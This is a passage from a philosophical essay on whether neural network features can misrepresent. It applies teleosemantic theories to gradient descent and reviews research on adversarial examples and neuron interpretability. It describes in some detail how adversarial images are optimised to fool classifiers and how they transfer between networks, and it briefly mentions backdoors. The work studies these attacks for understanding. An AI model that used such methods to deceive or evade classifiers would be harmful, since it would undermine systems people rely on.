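But the night cow problem returns at the last step. In training, the feature correlated equally well with horses, with things that were either horses or night cows, and with outlines that had no visible patches. Shea needs a reason to say that only the first correlation explains the success. All teleosemantic theories need such a reason, so they depend heavily on what training selects.

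### Gradient descent as selection

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to evolution. It argues that a language model undergoes a kind of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the number that measures the model's errors during training. Evolution compares many organisms, while training usually adjusts a single network. But several philosophers, including Dretske and David Papineau, already accept that learning within one individual can create functions.

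The adjustment, called gradient descent, changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here L is the loss on training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, N is the number of training images, and η is a small step size. The sum has one term for each training image and none for any other image. The training set had no images of cows at night, so whether the horse feature fired on them had no effect on the weight updates.

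Training still shaped the response. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs for outline, mane and patches, suppose that the loss on one horse image falls by 0.5 for each unit of extra activation, and that the learning rate η is 0.1. Gradient descent then raises the outline and mane weights by 0.05 each and lowers the threshold by 0.05. The neuron's activation rises by 0.15 on that horse and by 0.10 on a night cow, although the update used no night cow images.

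A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raises a problem for teleosemantics. If a person mistakes a cow at night for a horse, but none of their ancestors ever saw a cow at night, then selection never worked against that mistake. The person's response to this cow also came about in the same way as their response to any particular horse, as a side effect of responding usefully to some other animals. The commenter doesn't see how past selection could make one response a malfunction and not the other.

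The best reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). If balls in a toy fall through layers of progressively smaller holes, and the smallest balls all happen to be green, shaking the toy leaves the green balls at the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because only size affected which balls got through. Similarly, training selected a neuron that fires on horses and on cows at night, but only its firing on horses ever lowered the loss. Its function is therefore to fire on horses, and its response to cows at night is a by-product of selection, as the balls' colour was.

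This reply works well when the cow is treated as a separate cause, and so far it needs no teacher with intentions. But a grey horse in snow was not in the training set either. It contributed no gradient, and we don't want to call the response to it green paint. The reply therefore needs a description that covers the training horses and the grey horse but excludes the night cow. "Horse" does this. However, "a four-legged outline with no visible patches" fits the training images just as well and is closer to what the weights respond to, and it covers the night cow too.

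Fodor made the same complaint about the frog. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) presents his point as one about descriptions. If all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things, a biologist seems to have no reason to choose one description of the function over the other. Millikan and Neander gave the usual answer in a similar debate about rabbits that freeze when they see dogs. They argued that dogs explain why the freezing helped, because dogs eat rabbits and things that merely look like dogs don't.

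This answer is much harder to give for a classifier. A frog that swallows a pellet stays hungry whatever anyone calls the pellet, but a classifier has nothing comparable to hunger. Its loss depends only on its output and the recorded label, so the output "horse" counts as correct for a cardboard horse labeled "horse", just as it does for a living one. Engineers can restart training from the same initial weights, add cardboard horses, and see whether the neuron still develops, which is a test nobody can run on evolution. But they have to label the cardboard horses first, and the result will largely depend on the labels they choose. So the label, if anything, made the difference in training that size made in Sober's toy.

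Another commenter doubts that training puts pressure on any particular component. A network could recognise objects perfectly with units for things like "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", as long as it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. Fodor similarly doubted that natural selection could act on the firing of single neurons.

Gradient descent has one advantage over evolution, which is that it calculates a separate slope for every weight. But each slope depends on what the rest of the network is doing. With the usual loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the "horse" score is p − t, where p is the probability the network assigns to "horse" and t is 1 if the label is "horse" and 0 if it isn't. For an image of a cow at night labeled "cow", the slope that reaches the horse feature through that score is 90 times smaller when other features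 have lowered p to 0.01 than when p is 0.9.

### Which function counts

So far "function" has meant whatever lowered the training loss. But people also say a classifier's function is to get the labels right, or to do what its developer built it to do, and these functions can differ.

A hypothetical company wants to warn drivers about live horses near the road. It tells annotators to mark every picture that shows a horse, and they mark statues too. Occasionally an annotator clicks the wrong box and labels a mule as a horse or a horse as a cow. The table shows what the horse feature would represent under each choice of function. The last row covers a similar feature in a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one).

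| Function | Content of the horse feature | A firing that would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the training loss | An image with the recorded label "horse" | On a horse that someone recorded as a cow |
| Following the annotators' rule | An image that shows a horse, alive or in bronze | On a mule that someone recorded as a horse |
| Doing what the developer wants | A live horse near the road | On a bronze horse |
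| Predicting the next token | A text that continues as texts about horses do | On a text where words about horses are no likelier than usual |

Whether firing on the night cow is a mistake depends on the standard used. The cow had no recorded label, so the first function gives no clear answer. Under the annotators' rule, the firing is a mistake. The developer might be happy with it if the goal is for drivers to brake for large animals.

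The gap is wider for language models. If a story goes "She saddled the cow and", the next word could well be "rode", and a horse feature that fires there may improve the prediction. The firing is false as a claim about the story, which contains no horse, but it is fine as a contribution to predicting text. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, takes this second view of embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks learn for words. Using a theory like Millikan's, he concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear and also direct what the system does next. On that view, a network's embedding for "horse" is primarily about the words that appear around "horse".

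Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic that language models can represent things outside text. They think the best case is models trained further on human feedback, where people judge the answers and training favours the ones they prefer. If those judges care about truth, a feature can acquire a function connected with real horses. But the feature first formed while the model was learning to predict text, so it has two histories that could determine its function. Some philosophers of biology say that only recent selection determines a trait's function, with good reason, since a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On their view, the human feedback would determine what the feature represents. It's less clear what the feature represents if the feedback left it unchanged.

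The easiest standard to apply is what the developers wanted the network to do, and engineers are free to use it. A trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because someone designed it to do that. But content of this kind depends on people's intentions, like the meaning of a red octagon at a road junction. We can use this standard to judge whether the network does what its developers wanted, but not whether the network itself has mistaken a cow for a horse, because the answer could change if a new owner wanted something different from the same network.

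### Swampman and accounts without a selective past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks just as Davidson would. But no selection process shaped any part of him, so on the standard teleosemantic theories his thoughts aren't about anything and therefore can't be wrong.

The network equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights exactly. It would classify every horse and every cow at night as the trained network does, but its horse feature would have no function, so its firing could never be a mistake. Millikan and Neander accept the same result for Swampman and argue that our intuitions about him are unreliable. According to Landau and Keren, Shea answers that Swampman would have no settled contents at first but would acquire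 them by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. If nobody trained the file further, its features would not acquire contents this way.

Historical theories have the uncomfortable implication that a network and its chance copy could differ in how often they are wrong, even though they have identical weights and behave identically on every input. Such a copy is too improbable to worry engineers, but the implication has led some philosophers, such as Bence Nanay, to try to define a trait's function by what the trait would contribute to an organism's fitness, whatever its past. The commenters on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggest two other approaches that don't depend on past selection.

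One commenter proposes that a horse neuron's response to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads the observer to make bad predictions. Suppose the observer is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the neuron leads them to expect brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be what it means. If they confidently expect a horse and the torch shows a cow, they were wrong. The penalty for a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If the animal is a cow, the penalty is 1 bit for an observer who gave that a probability of 0.5 and about 4.3 bits for one who gave it 0.05.

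An experimenter could apply this to a network that predicts the next frame of a video or cleans up noisy pictures. If turning up the horse feature makes the network add a mane to the cow, that looks like a mistake, and we can see it without knowing anything about the network's training. When a network predicts pixels or tokens, we can compare its output with the pixel or token that actually comes next. This weakens the objection that predictions need contents of their own before they can be false.

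The more serious difficulty is that a prediction depends on every layer after the feature as well as on the feature. Suppose the feature fires on a real horse with a patched coat, and the later layers predict a plain brown coat. The firing led to a bad prediction, so on this account it was a mistake, even though there was a horse. A firing can also be wrong without leading to a bad prediction. Another commenter notes that a glue sold as "plastic epoxy" isn't chemically an epoxy, but people who believe it is will almost never go wrong as a result. So bad predictions are good evidence that something in the network has gone wrong, but we can't tell from them which state was wrong.

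The other suggestion is to judge a response by the selection it will face in future. If someone sees a cow at night and says "I saw a horse", a friend might reply that it was a cow and that you can tell from the horns. If the response to night cows then disappears, it was a malfunction all along. If future selection would instead favour firing on night cows, the commenter is content to call the feature a detector of horses or cows at night.

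A feature's firing could count as a mistake if further training would weaken it. This test works even when the original training set had no images like the input, and it is easy to calculate. If a horse feature fires on an image of a cow at night, an engineer can give the network that image with the label "cow" and see whether gradient descent would lower the feature's activation. But the result depends on the label the engineer chooses. If the company plans to merge horses and cows into a single class called "livestock", the next round of training may well strengthen the response. Whether the firing is a mistake would then depend on the company's plans, and if the company deletes the network instead of training it further, the question may have no answer.

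Future training can also remove responses that were right. A company might retrain an image model to stop recognising celebrities, to protect their privacy. That would not make the model's earlier response to a picture of Halle Berry an error about who was in the picture. Training might also correct the output for the cow at night without changing the horse feature, by building a later feature that detects the missing mane and cancels the output "horse". The horse feature would then keep firing at cows at night, and future training would never correct it.

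## Do adversarial examples show that classifiers track real properties people miss?

When a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a dog "cat", the alteration may have added a property that really is associated with cats but that people can't see. The classifier would then be responding to deliberately added evidence rather than to noise, and it is less clear that its output would be a mistake. Researchers have tested part of this idea by training networks only on adversarial images.

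### From noise to transfer

Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that the network in the panda example labeled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of painted house fronts that looks real only from the expected viewpoint.

An early explanation of adversarial examples was overfitting. Any set of training photographs contains coincidences. Several of the gibbon photographs might happen to have a similar speck in one corner, for example, and a network with millions of adjustable weights can come to rely on it. An attacker who adds the speck to another image then gets the label "gibbon". On this view, the network has learned noise from the training set along with the real appearance of gibbons, and adversarial images contain that noise.

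An adversarial image made for one network often fools others, and they tend to give the same wrong label. This would rarely happen if the images exploited only accidents of training, because networks that start from different random weights and learn from different photographs should pick up different accidents. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often it happens on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard attack that changed no colour value by more than 8/255 produced the chosen wrong label 99.6% of the time in the network it targeted and 52.1% of the time in a newly trained network. When he instead limited the overall size of the change, at a fairly generous level, the rate in the new network was 82.5%. If the new network's errors were random, it would choose the same wrong class at most about one time in nine.

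Nakkiran's networks all learned from the same photographs, so they might have fitted some of the same chance patterns. That can't explain why adversarial examples also transfer between networks with different training sets, as the early studies found. But transfer alone doesn't show that the networks track a real property of gibbons, because networks with similar designs might share a flaw.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

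Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that separately trained networks agree because ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. The "features" in their title are patterns in the input, not parts of a network. Formally, a feature in this sense is any function f that assigns a number to every image, such as a score for how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A pattern f is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

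E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after an attacker has done their worst, that is, if for some γ > 0,

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x, and "inf" takes the lowest value over those changes. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive average on ordinary images but a negative average under attack.

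Suppose an ear score is +1 for 80% of cats and −1 for the rest, and −1 for 80% of dogs and +1 for the rest. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the permitted changes can move the score by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is 0.5, so it is robust. A texture score is right for 90% of animals, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the texture is spread faintly over thousands of colour values, and small changes to all of them can move the score by 2. Its usefulness under attack is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so it now indicates the wrong animal.

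Ordinary training selects patterns only by how well they predict the label, so a classifier would rely on the texture at least as much as on the ears, even though a person would call the ears the real sign of a cat. Which patterns count as robust also depends on people, because they choose Δ to contain changes they can't see or don't care about. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

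### Training on nothing but wrong labels

The most surprising evidence for this proposal came from an experiment on CIFAR-10.

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier. It was right on 95.3% of the test images, which they had kept out of training.
2. For each training image they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random. In the other they always took the next class on the list, so that the target for every bird was "cat" and the target for every deer was "dog".
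3. They altered the image in 100 small steps, each of which made the classifier more inclined to give the target label, and kept the total change so small that the picture looked nearly the same.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. They tested the new network on the ordinary test images, with the true labels.

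In the next-class version, every training picture labeled "cat" looks like a bird to a person. A network that learned only what people see in these pictures would call birds "cat" and deer "dog", and would get every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With random targets, it classified 63.3% correctly. On a set of larger photographs, sorted into nine broad classes of animal, accuracy was 64.4% with next-class targets and 87.9% with random targets.

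The natural explanation is that the changes to the birds introduced a pattern that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats. The new network learned to link this pattern with the label "cat", so it gave the right answer when the pattern appeared in the test photographs.

The higher scores, from random targets, are the weaker evidence. In the ear example with only cats and dogs, random labels have no connection with ears, so the ear score's usefulness in the relabeled set starts at 0. But the attack pushes each image slightly towards its new label, and if it moves the ear score by 0.1 in that direction, the usefulness becomes 0.1. A new network could therefore learn a little about ears, which people can see. If the experimenters instead swap every cat's label with every dog's, a fully reliable ear score starts with a usefulness of −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a network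 that relies on ears gets the test images wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether visible patterns had leaked into the two relabeled datasets. He trained simple classifiers on each, using only ten patterns that he could prove were robust. The classifier trained on the random-target dataset reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so visible patterns had leaked into that dataset. The one trained on the next-class dataset reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. It is therefore hard to attribute the earlier 43.7% result from the next-class dataset to anything people can see.

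Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five different designs on the next-class dataset. The designs that reached higher accuracy on ordinary images were fooled more often by the original network's adversarial images. We would expect this if adversarial images transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same faint patterns.

### A dataset without the fragile patterns

If non-robust patterns cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training data should reduce it. To find out which patterns to keep, Ilyas and colleagues first produced a robust classifier by adversarial training. This method minimises the loss L on the worst permitted version of each image,

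E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y) ],

so relying on a pattern that an attacker can reverse is costly. Then, for each training image x, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the activations in the robust classifier's last hidden layer were close to those for x. They gave the result x's label. Patterns that the robust classifier uses still go with the label in this "robustified" dataset, whereas other patterns mostly come from the unrelated image and predict nothing.

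They trained a new network on these images without any attacks. As a control, they used the same method to build a second dataset from an ordinary classifier. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. The last two columns show accuracy when an attacker can change each image by the stated overall length, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | No attack | Change up to 0.25 | Change up to 0.5 |
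|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the vulnerability can't come entirely from how people design or train networks. The robustified network also did worse on ordinary images, which Buckner cites as part of the evidence that the missing patterns were useful. But the control network also lost almost 8 points, so most of that drop may come from the method of building the images.

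This half of the evidence has held up less well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified dataset and used AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, to test a network trained on it. When the attacks could change each colour value by at most 4/255, the network classified only 12.37% of images correctly. The researchers concluded that the data and the model both contribute to the vulnerability.

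### Distillation

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. In one, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace argued that the next-class result is a case of model distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its outputs. The first classifier determined which changes went with which label, so the relabeled dataset contains information about that classifier.

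Wallace showed that a new network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody alters the images. He trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, ran it on the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, labeled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these alone classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. He also ran a classifier for handwritten digits on pictures of clothes, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothes pictures with these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly.

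In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that their result holds when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It can only be learning the patterns that the old one used, which is their hypothesis. If those patterns were noise, the new network would do badly on new photographs. Wallace's results with unaltered images fit the same account. A half-trained classifier may label a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green, and a second network can then learn from that mislabeled image to associate green with "frog".

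This seems right as far as accuracy on new photographs goes. Another of Wallace's examples helps show why. He gave random labels to 32 points on a plane, trained a small network until it had memorised them, and then trained a second network on adversarial examples made from the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels. Since those labels were random, one network can copy another without any real pattern to learn. But he tested the second network on the same points the first had memorised. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, neither network had trained on the test images, so memorising accidental details of the training images would have helped little.

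Wallace's results undermine the quick inference from "the new network learned about eights from these pictures" to "these pictures contain eights". The pictures show dresses, not eights, even though they evidently share something with handwritten eights, or at least have something that a digit classifier responds to.

### Adversarial images that carry no such pattern

Nakkiran built adversarial images that fool one network and almost no other. A standard attack on a network f lowers its loss on a target class t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks, f₁ to f₁₀, and lowered

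L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

instead, where y is the true class. The altered image must therefore get the wrong label from f and the right one from the others. These images fooled f 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

He then repeated the next-class experiment with these images. The new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly. It gave 75.9% of them the next class on the list, so it had learned to call birds "cat", as a person would from the same training set. The images contained nothing that helped a new network recognise real cats. This may be partly because the second term of the formula strengthens whatever the other networks use to recognise the bird, so the images differ from ordinary adversarial images in more than lacking the cat pattern.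 Even so, f labelled them "cat" in response to something that doesn't help other networks recognise cats.

He also repeated the experiment with the standard attack. Under the 8/255 limit, the new network gave the true class for 23.7% of test images and the next class for 40.4%, so the visible content influenced it more than the hidden pattern did. When he limited the overall size of the change, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. The hidden patterns are real enough to have an effect in both cases, but how much a new network learns from them depends on the attack.

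Nakkiran also showed that overfitting can make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Each of his images was black (−1) or white (+1) all over, apart from a little noise, and 10% of the images had wrong labels. A simple rule classifies them correctly even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, classified almost every test image differently when the pixels changed by 0.01. The same network had been robust after one pass through the data. The early view was therefore correct about some adversarial examples.

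Engstrom and colleagues accept all this and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since the images that didn't transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. Later work has kept the distinction between bugs and useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for images that fool a network without directly using non-robust features, and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights.

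So these experiments give no general answer to the question about altered dogs. An altered dog picture that fools one network may contain a pattern associated with cats, or it may exploit a quirk of that network. Looking at the picture won't show which, but testing it on other networks gives a good clue.

### Patterns that help with only one task

Li and colleagues raised a different doubt, that the non-robust patterns might only be shortcuts for assigning labels. To check, they tested whether the patterns help with other tasks. They used three methods that need no labels to train networks on images rebuilt to contain only these patterns. One method trains a network to match two edited versions of the same photograph, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal activations and divided its accuracy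 by the accuracy they got from ordinary images.

The lowest ratio on CIFAR-10 across these three methods and ordinary classification was 0.307 for the non-robust patterns and 0.791 for the robust ones. Adversarial images showed the same division. They transferred well between networks of different designs trained to classify, but poorly between networks of the same design trained on different tasks. Changes that disrupted the matching task lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while changes aimed at classification lowered it to 0.78%. The separation isn't complete, because a simplified attack on the matching task lowered classification accuracy to 33.20%.

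Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "not real features" and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark planted in training images so that a network will link it with a label. They count a pattern as truly useful only if it works for every training method. This seems too strict a test of whether a pattern is real. A chemical in the blood can be an excellent sign of an illness even if it doesn't help anyone guess the colour of the patient's eyes. Their results do show that the patterns have a narrower use than ears or fur, and that whether a network picks them up from photographs depends on what it is learning to do.

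### Does "cat" mean "cat, or anything with this pattern"?

Suppose an ordinary classifier relies partly on a faint pattern that is common in photographs of cats. Someone adds the pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the classifier outputs "cat". That output is true if it means "cat, or carrier of this pattern", but false if it means "cat" and the pattern is only evidence of cats.

The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues don't show whether the narrow or the broad content is correct, because both fit the finding that the pattern is correlated with cats in ordinary photographs. But they make it harder to argue for the broad content because the network responds to something real. A doctor might diagnose an illness from a chemical in a blood sample that someone has contaminated. The chemical is in the sample and invisible to the naked eye, but the patient is well and the diagnosis is false. We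 don't conclude that the name of the illness means "ill, or has a contaminated sample".

The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can order another test and withdraw the diagnosis, while an image classifier can't revise its output. The doctor's ability to do this is part of why we think the word refers to the illness and not to the chemical. The classifier does use other evidence, such as the ears, and in the altered photograph this evidence presumably still favoured "dog" but had less influence than the added pattern. Whether this use of other evidence is enough to make the pattern a sign of cats, rather than part of what "cat" means for the network, depends on the theory of content we accept.

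The answer may also differ between parts of the network. An early neuron that responds only to the pattern could fire correctly on the altered dog image even though the final output, "cat", is wrong. Similarly, a neuron that represents white fences fires correctly on a fence with no horse beside it.

The network from the next-class experiment never trained on a correctly labeled cat, because all its training images labeled "cat" were altered birds. If the labels used in training set the standard for a network's errors, this network is right to output "cat" for one of those altered birds. The original classifier, which learned from real cats, gives the same output for the same picture and is wrong. When the new network labels a real cat "cat", that counts as a success because its 43.7% accuracy measures agreement with people's labels, not with the labels it learned from. On a theory where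 content depends only on what a state responds to, the two networks' "cat" outputs could mean the same thing, provided that they respond alike.

The pattern could be a real property of the photographs that people miss without being a property of the objects in them. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. If the pictures of cats had tended to come from websites that compressed their files in a distinctive way, traces of the compression would predict "cat" in both sets.

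### Lens flares and the colour of emeralds

Buckner thinks the debate has overlooked the possibility that the patterns are artefacts, meaning systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Critics treat the patterns as noise, and defenders treat them as part of the world. A lens flare, for example, reliably indicates a bright light near the edge of the scene, but there was no glowing ring in front of the camera. Similarly, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener concludes that the horn itself changed, while someone who understands the effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

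His example from mathematics is closer to what a network does. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps between two values, but near each jump the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, helps locate the jump but is misleading about the signal's value there. With a heartbeat signal, an analyst could use the overshoot to pick out parts of the rhythm, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage might be a serious mistake.

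The non-robust patterns might similarly come from how networks transform an image. Ilyas and colleagues' definition can't exclude this, since it counts every function of the image as a feature. Their result held across different network designs, which is evidence against an artefact peculiar to one design, though networks that share basic operations could also share artefacts. Buckner suggests triangulation, which means applying many methods to the same data and trusting patterns more when all the methods find them. The later experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to such a test, and the patterns did poorly. If they are artefacts, they seem to depend more on the training task than on the network's design.

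Calling the pattern an artefact doesn't settle whether the classifier's label for the altered dog image is false. If someone paints a lens flare onto a photograph, a viewer who infers a bright lamp is mistaken, but the flare was still evidence of a lamp. Buckner also admits that whether we call something an artefact can depend on our purposes, and that people are not a reliable measure of what is real. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor, where most people have three, and a real colour pattern in plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to a bird.

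He connects the problem to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green before time t or blue after it, where t is some future date. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims lead us to expect different colours after t, and nobody takes the second seriously.

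Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition contains an "or" and a date, since whether a term needs such a definition depends on which terms we start with. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", which means "blue before t or green after it", we have to define "green" as "grue before t or bleen after it". He concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

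"Cat or carrier of the pattern" is much like "grue". In ordinary photographs it may apply to nearly the same things as "cat", and the two differ clearly only when someone alters a picture of a dog to add the pattern. Nakkiran raises a related objection to the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues. For any robust feature, he notes, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the ordinary data, so whether a dataset contains non-robust features depends on which functions we consider. We also can't exclude the broad content merely because it contains an "or". For a network whose early layers respond to faint textures, the texture may be a simpler property than "cat".

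Buckner sees the same gerrymandering in features that combine a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this kind of feature. Suppose a score is the sum of an ear score and a second number that is 0 in ordinary photographs but that an attacker can push to −2 with an invisible change. The sum predicts "cat" only because of the ears, but the attacker can reverse it. If all non-robust features were like this, networks would have discovered nothing new about cats. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the next-class experiment would then have failed, because the attack would change only the useless number and the ears would still be paired with the wrong label. The new network's 43.7% accuracy therefore suggests that at least some fragile patterns predict the class even without visible ones.

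W. V. Quine gave the best-known answer to Goodman. He argued that green things strike us as similar, and grue things don't, because evolution shaped our senses to notice groupings that helped our ancestors survive. He thought these groupings were a rough guide to natural kinds, the categories that science can build on. The non-robust patterns are unnatural by this standard, since by definition people don't respond to them. But as Buckner stresses, Quine expected a mature science to replace our inborn sense of similarity with whatever categories predict best. So a pattern that looks like static to us may still be real.

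Quine's answer also helps only a little with the content of a network's states. It explains why a person who learns "cat" from photographs of cats ends up with the concept of a cat. A classifier doesn't share that person's evolutionary history, and the labels it learns from may fit the narrow and the broad content about equally well.

### Concepts that people lack

In a 2023 article in *Synthese*, the philosopher Florian Boge argues that neural networks can develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people. For example, a structure that lets a network group cats together and treat new ones the same way would be a proxy for the concept "cat", whether or not anything in the network means "cat".

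Boge is most concerned with proxies for properties that researchers don't know about. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of its questioners. Researchers use his name for a network that succeeds by an irrelevant shortcut. Boge worries about the reverse, an "actually smart Hans", which succeeds on scientific data because it tracks something relevant that people have no concept of. Its users would get correct predictions without understanding the subject any better.

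If a classifier has such a proxy, an interpretability researcher will probably mislabel it. People have no word for the faint pattern, so the researcher would most likely name the feature "cat", after the visible things that activate it. When the feature fired on an altered image of a dog, the researcher would record an error or call the feature polysemantic, even though it had responded to the same property each time.

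The next-class experiment makes it plausible that image classifiers contain structures like this, because a network reached 43.7% accuracy largely through patterns that nobody can name. But a network that relied on traces of file compression would produce the same figure. To tell whether the patterns reflect real properties of cats or quirks of the dataset, researchers would need to test whether the patterns still predict "cat" in photographs that other people took with other cameras and stored in other ways.

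## What happens inside a network when an adversarial image makes a feature fire?

The experiments with relabeled images measured only a network's final output. But an attack can change that output only by changing the activity of features inside the network, and researchers have labeled some of these features, for example as "bird head". Examining the labeled features shows which of them misfire and, to some extent, why.

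### Bird-head neurons without birds

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, studied three image classifiers called AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They started with 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For each photograph x, they took the ten classes to which the classifiers gave the lowest probability and made an altered copy x\* aimed at each one. An optimiser produced each copy by minimising

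λ · d(x, x\*) + Σᵢ ℓ(y\*, fᵢ(x\*)).

Here d is the distance between the two images, ℓ is the loss of classifier fᵢ on the target class y\*, and λ sets how much the distance counts. The sum covers all three classifiers, so each alteration had to work on all of them.

For every neuron, the team then compared the 1% of ordinary photographs that activated it most with the 1% of altered images that did. Based on the ordinary photographs, neuron 147 in a late layer of VGG-16 appears to detect bird heads. But the altered images that activated it most showed all kinds of objects, and the classifier labeled most of them as birds. The neuron also did not respond to altered images of birds.

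Other neurons followed the same pattern. If the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly came from a few closely related classes, the altered images that activated it most strongly tended to show something else but have one of those classes as the attack's target label. So attacks most thoroughly misled the neurons that looked most like object detectors.

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, a shorter paper with the same title, defined the consistency of a neuron n with a concept c as

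Pr(x contains c | x activates n).

This is close to Dretske's conditional probability without his requirement of certainty, and it depends on which images we count. Of the VGG-16 neurons tested, 34.6% matched some object on ordinary images, but only 6.4% did on adversarial images.

Both papers tested adversarial training as a way to repair the neurons. The training added a penalty whenever an altered image produced different internal activations from the original. In the 2017 experiments, the ordinary and altered images that activated a neuron most strongly showed similar things after this training. In the later experiments, the share of neurons that matched an object on adversarial images rose from 6.4% to 17.4% in VGG-16, but only from 6.1% to 6.8% in ResNet-18.

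Dong and colleagues conclude that the neurons "do not truly detect semantic objects/parts", which would mean that neuron 147 was never a bird-head detector. This follows only if a detector can't be fooled, but a smoke alarm set off by steam is still a smoke alarm. VGG-16 presumably uses neuron 147 to compute its score for "bird", so an optimiser that had to raise that score would probably also raise the neuron's activation. In that case the experiment gives the bird-head label some support, at least on Millikan's theory, because it suggests that later layers use the neuron as a sign of birds. On Neander's theory we would also need to know what in the altered image the neuron was responding to.

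### How one feature's activity leaks into another

The feature may fire because activity leaks in from other features, rather than because it is responding to anything in particular. This idea predates Elhage and colleagues, but they demonstrated the leakage in small networks and connected it with adversarial examples.

Superposition, the storing of features along overlapping directions, works because a layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If most features are absent from most inputs, features stored this way will rarely get in each other's way. The layer's activity is then the sum of each feature's activation aᵢ times its direction fᵢ, where each direction has length 1. A later layer reads feature j by measuring the activity along fⱼ, which gives

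rⱼ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ),

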